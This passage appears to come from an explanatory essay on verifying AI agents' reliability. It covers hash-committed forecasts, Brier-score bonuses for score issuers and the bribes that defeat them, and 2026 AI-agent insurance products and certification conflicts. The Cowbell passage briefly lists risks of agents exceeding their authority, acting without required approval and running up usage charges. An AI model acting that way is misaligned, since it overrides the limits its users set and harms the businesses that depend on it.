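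A platform can stop an issuer from revising or dropping bad forecasts by requiring it to publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of its full list of forecasts before the work begins. When the issuer later releases the list, anyone can check that it matches the hash. An issuer could still publish different sets of forecasts under several names and advertise the luckiest set, so the platform also has to know who is behind each name.

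### Paying issuers for accuracy

Providers that pay for their own scores can look for a lenient issuer. Clients, or a marketplace acting for them, could instead pay the issuer a bonus per job of

K(B₀ − B),

where B is the Brier score of its forecasts, B₀ is the Brier score of a simple benchmark and K sets the size of the bonus. In the earlier example of routine and hard repairs, always forecasting the overall success rate gives a Brier score of 0.21, correct separate forecasts give 0.17 and the overstated ones give 0.176. With K = 10, the issuer earns 0.40 per job for the correct forecasts, 0.34 for the overstated ones and nothing for repeating the average.

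The bonus rewards useful forecasts, but a bribe can outweigh it. Raising an agent's score from a true 0.76 to 0.80 increases the Brier score by only 0.0016, which costs the issuer 0.016 per job, while the provider gains a fee of 4 from each extra job it wins. To offset a bribe of just 0.4 per job, K would have to be 250, and the bonus for correct forecasts would then be 10 per job, more than twice the agent's fee. The platform would therefore also have to ban providers from paying issuers and enforce the ban.

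Clients who don't contribute can still read a published score. A charge on every job would spread the cost, but at K = 10 the charge would be up to 0.40, as much as the marketplace's whole commission.

### Insurance

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Suppose it promises to pay the engineer 30 if agent B's repair fails. B fails 6% of the time, so claims average 1.8 per job. If the insurer believes the failure rate is 2% and charges 0.6, it loses an average of 1.2 per job.

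With full cover, the engineer receives 30 whether or not the repair works, so she doesn't need to know B's success rate. She pays the fee and the premium, so delegating is worthwhile if the premium is below 6, the effort of doing the repair herself minus the fee. But full cover gives her less reason to describe the fault carefully, so an insurer may leave part of the loss with her.

The policies announced in 2026 cover organizations rather than single jobs. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) launched separate cover for losses from AI errors, underperformance and agents' actions, with limits of at least $25 million per organization. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla tests models before it agrees to cover them and declines medical diagnostics and mental health applications. The reinsurer Munich Re covers companies that build models as well as companies that use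 them.

Insurers are only starting to offer smaller firms cover for AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell for small and medium-sized US businesses, available from January 1, 2027. It applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. It may pay for correcting the output, misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, links the launch to the spread of AI exclusions in standard policies, so a firm's existing insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes.

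Some insurance depends on certification. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced a policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents after they passed AIUC-1 certification, which involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. That number doesn't show how many of the tests the agents passed. Even if an agent passed all 5,000, the upper bound of 0.06% on its failure rate would apply only to situations like the simulated ones.

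Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The provider chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. However, AIUC retests agents every quarter, and its founders argue that the company would directly bear losses on certified agents.

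The strength of that argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. According to its announcement, "leading insurers" offer the policy. If a certifier bore 10% of the losses, overlooking 100,000 in expected claims would cost it 10,000, which could be less than it earned from the certificate. Armilla likewise writes its policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, so the firm that tests a model may not pay most of the claims.

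To check insurers' estimates, clients would need to know how many jobs the policies covered and how many led to claims. It is unclear whether any insurer publishes such figures for AI agents, and none can exist for Cowbell's policy before 2027. A premium for a whole firm also reflects the risks of many kinds of task, plus the insurer's costs and profit, so the engineer can't use it to work out how likely an agent is to repair her login service.
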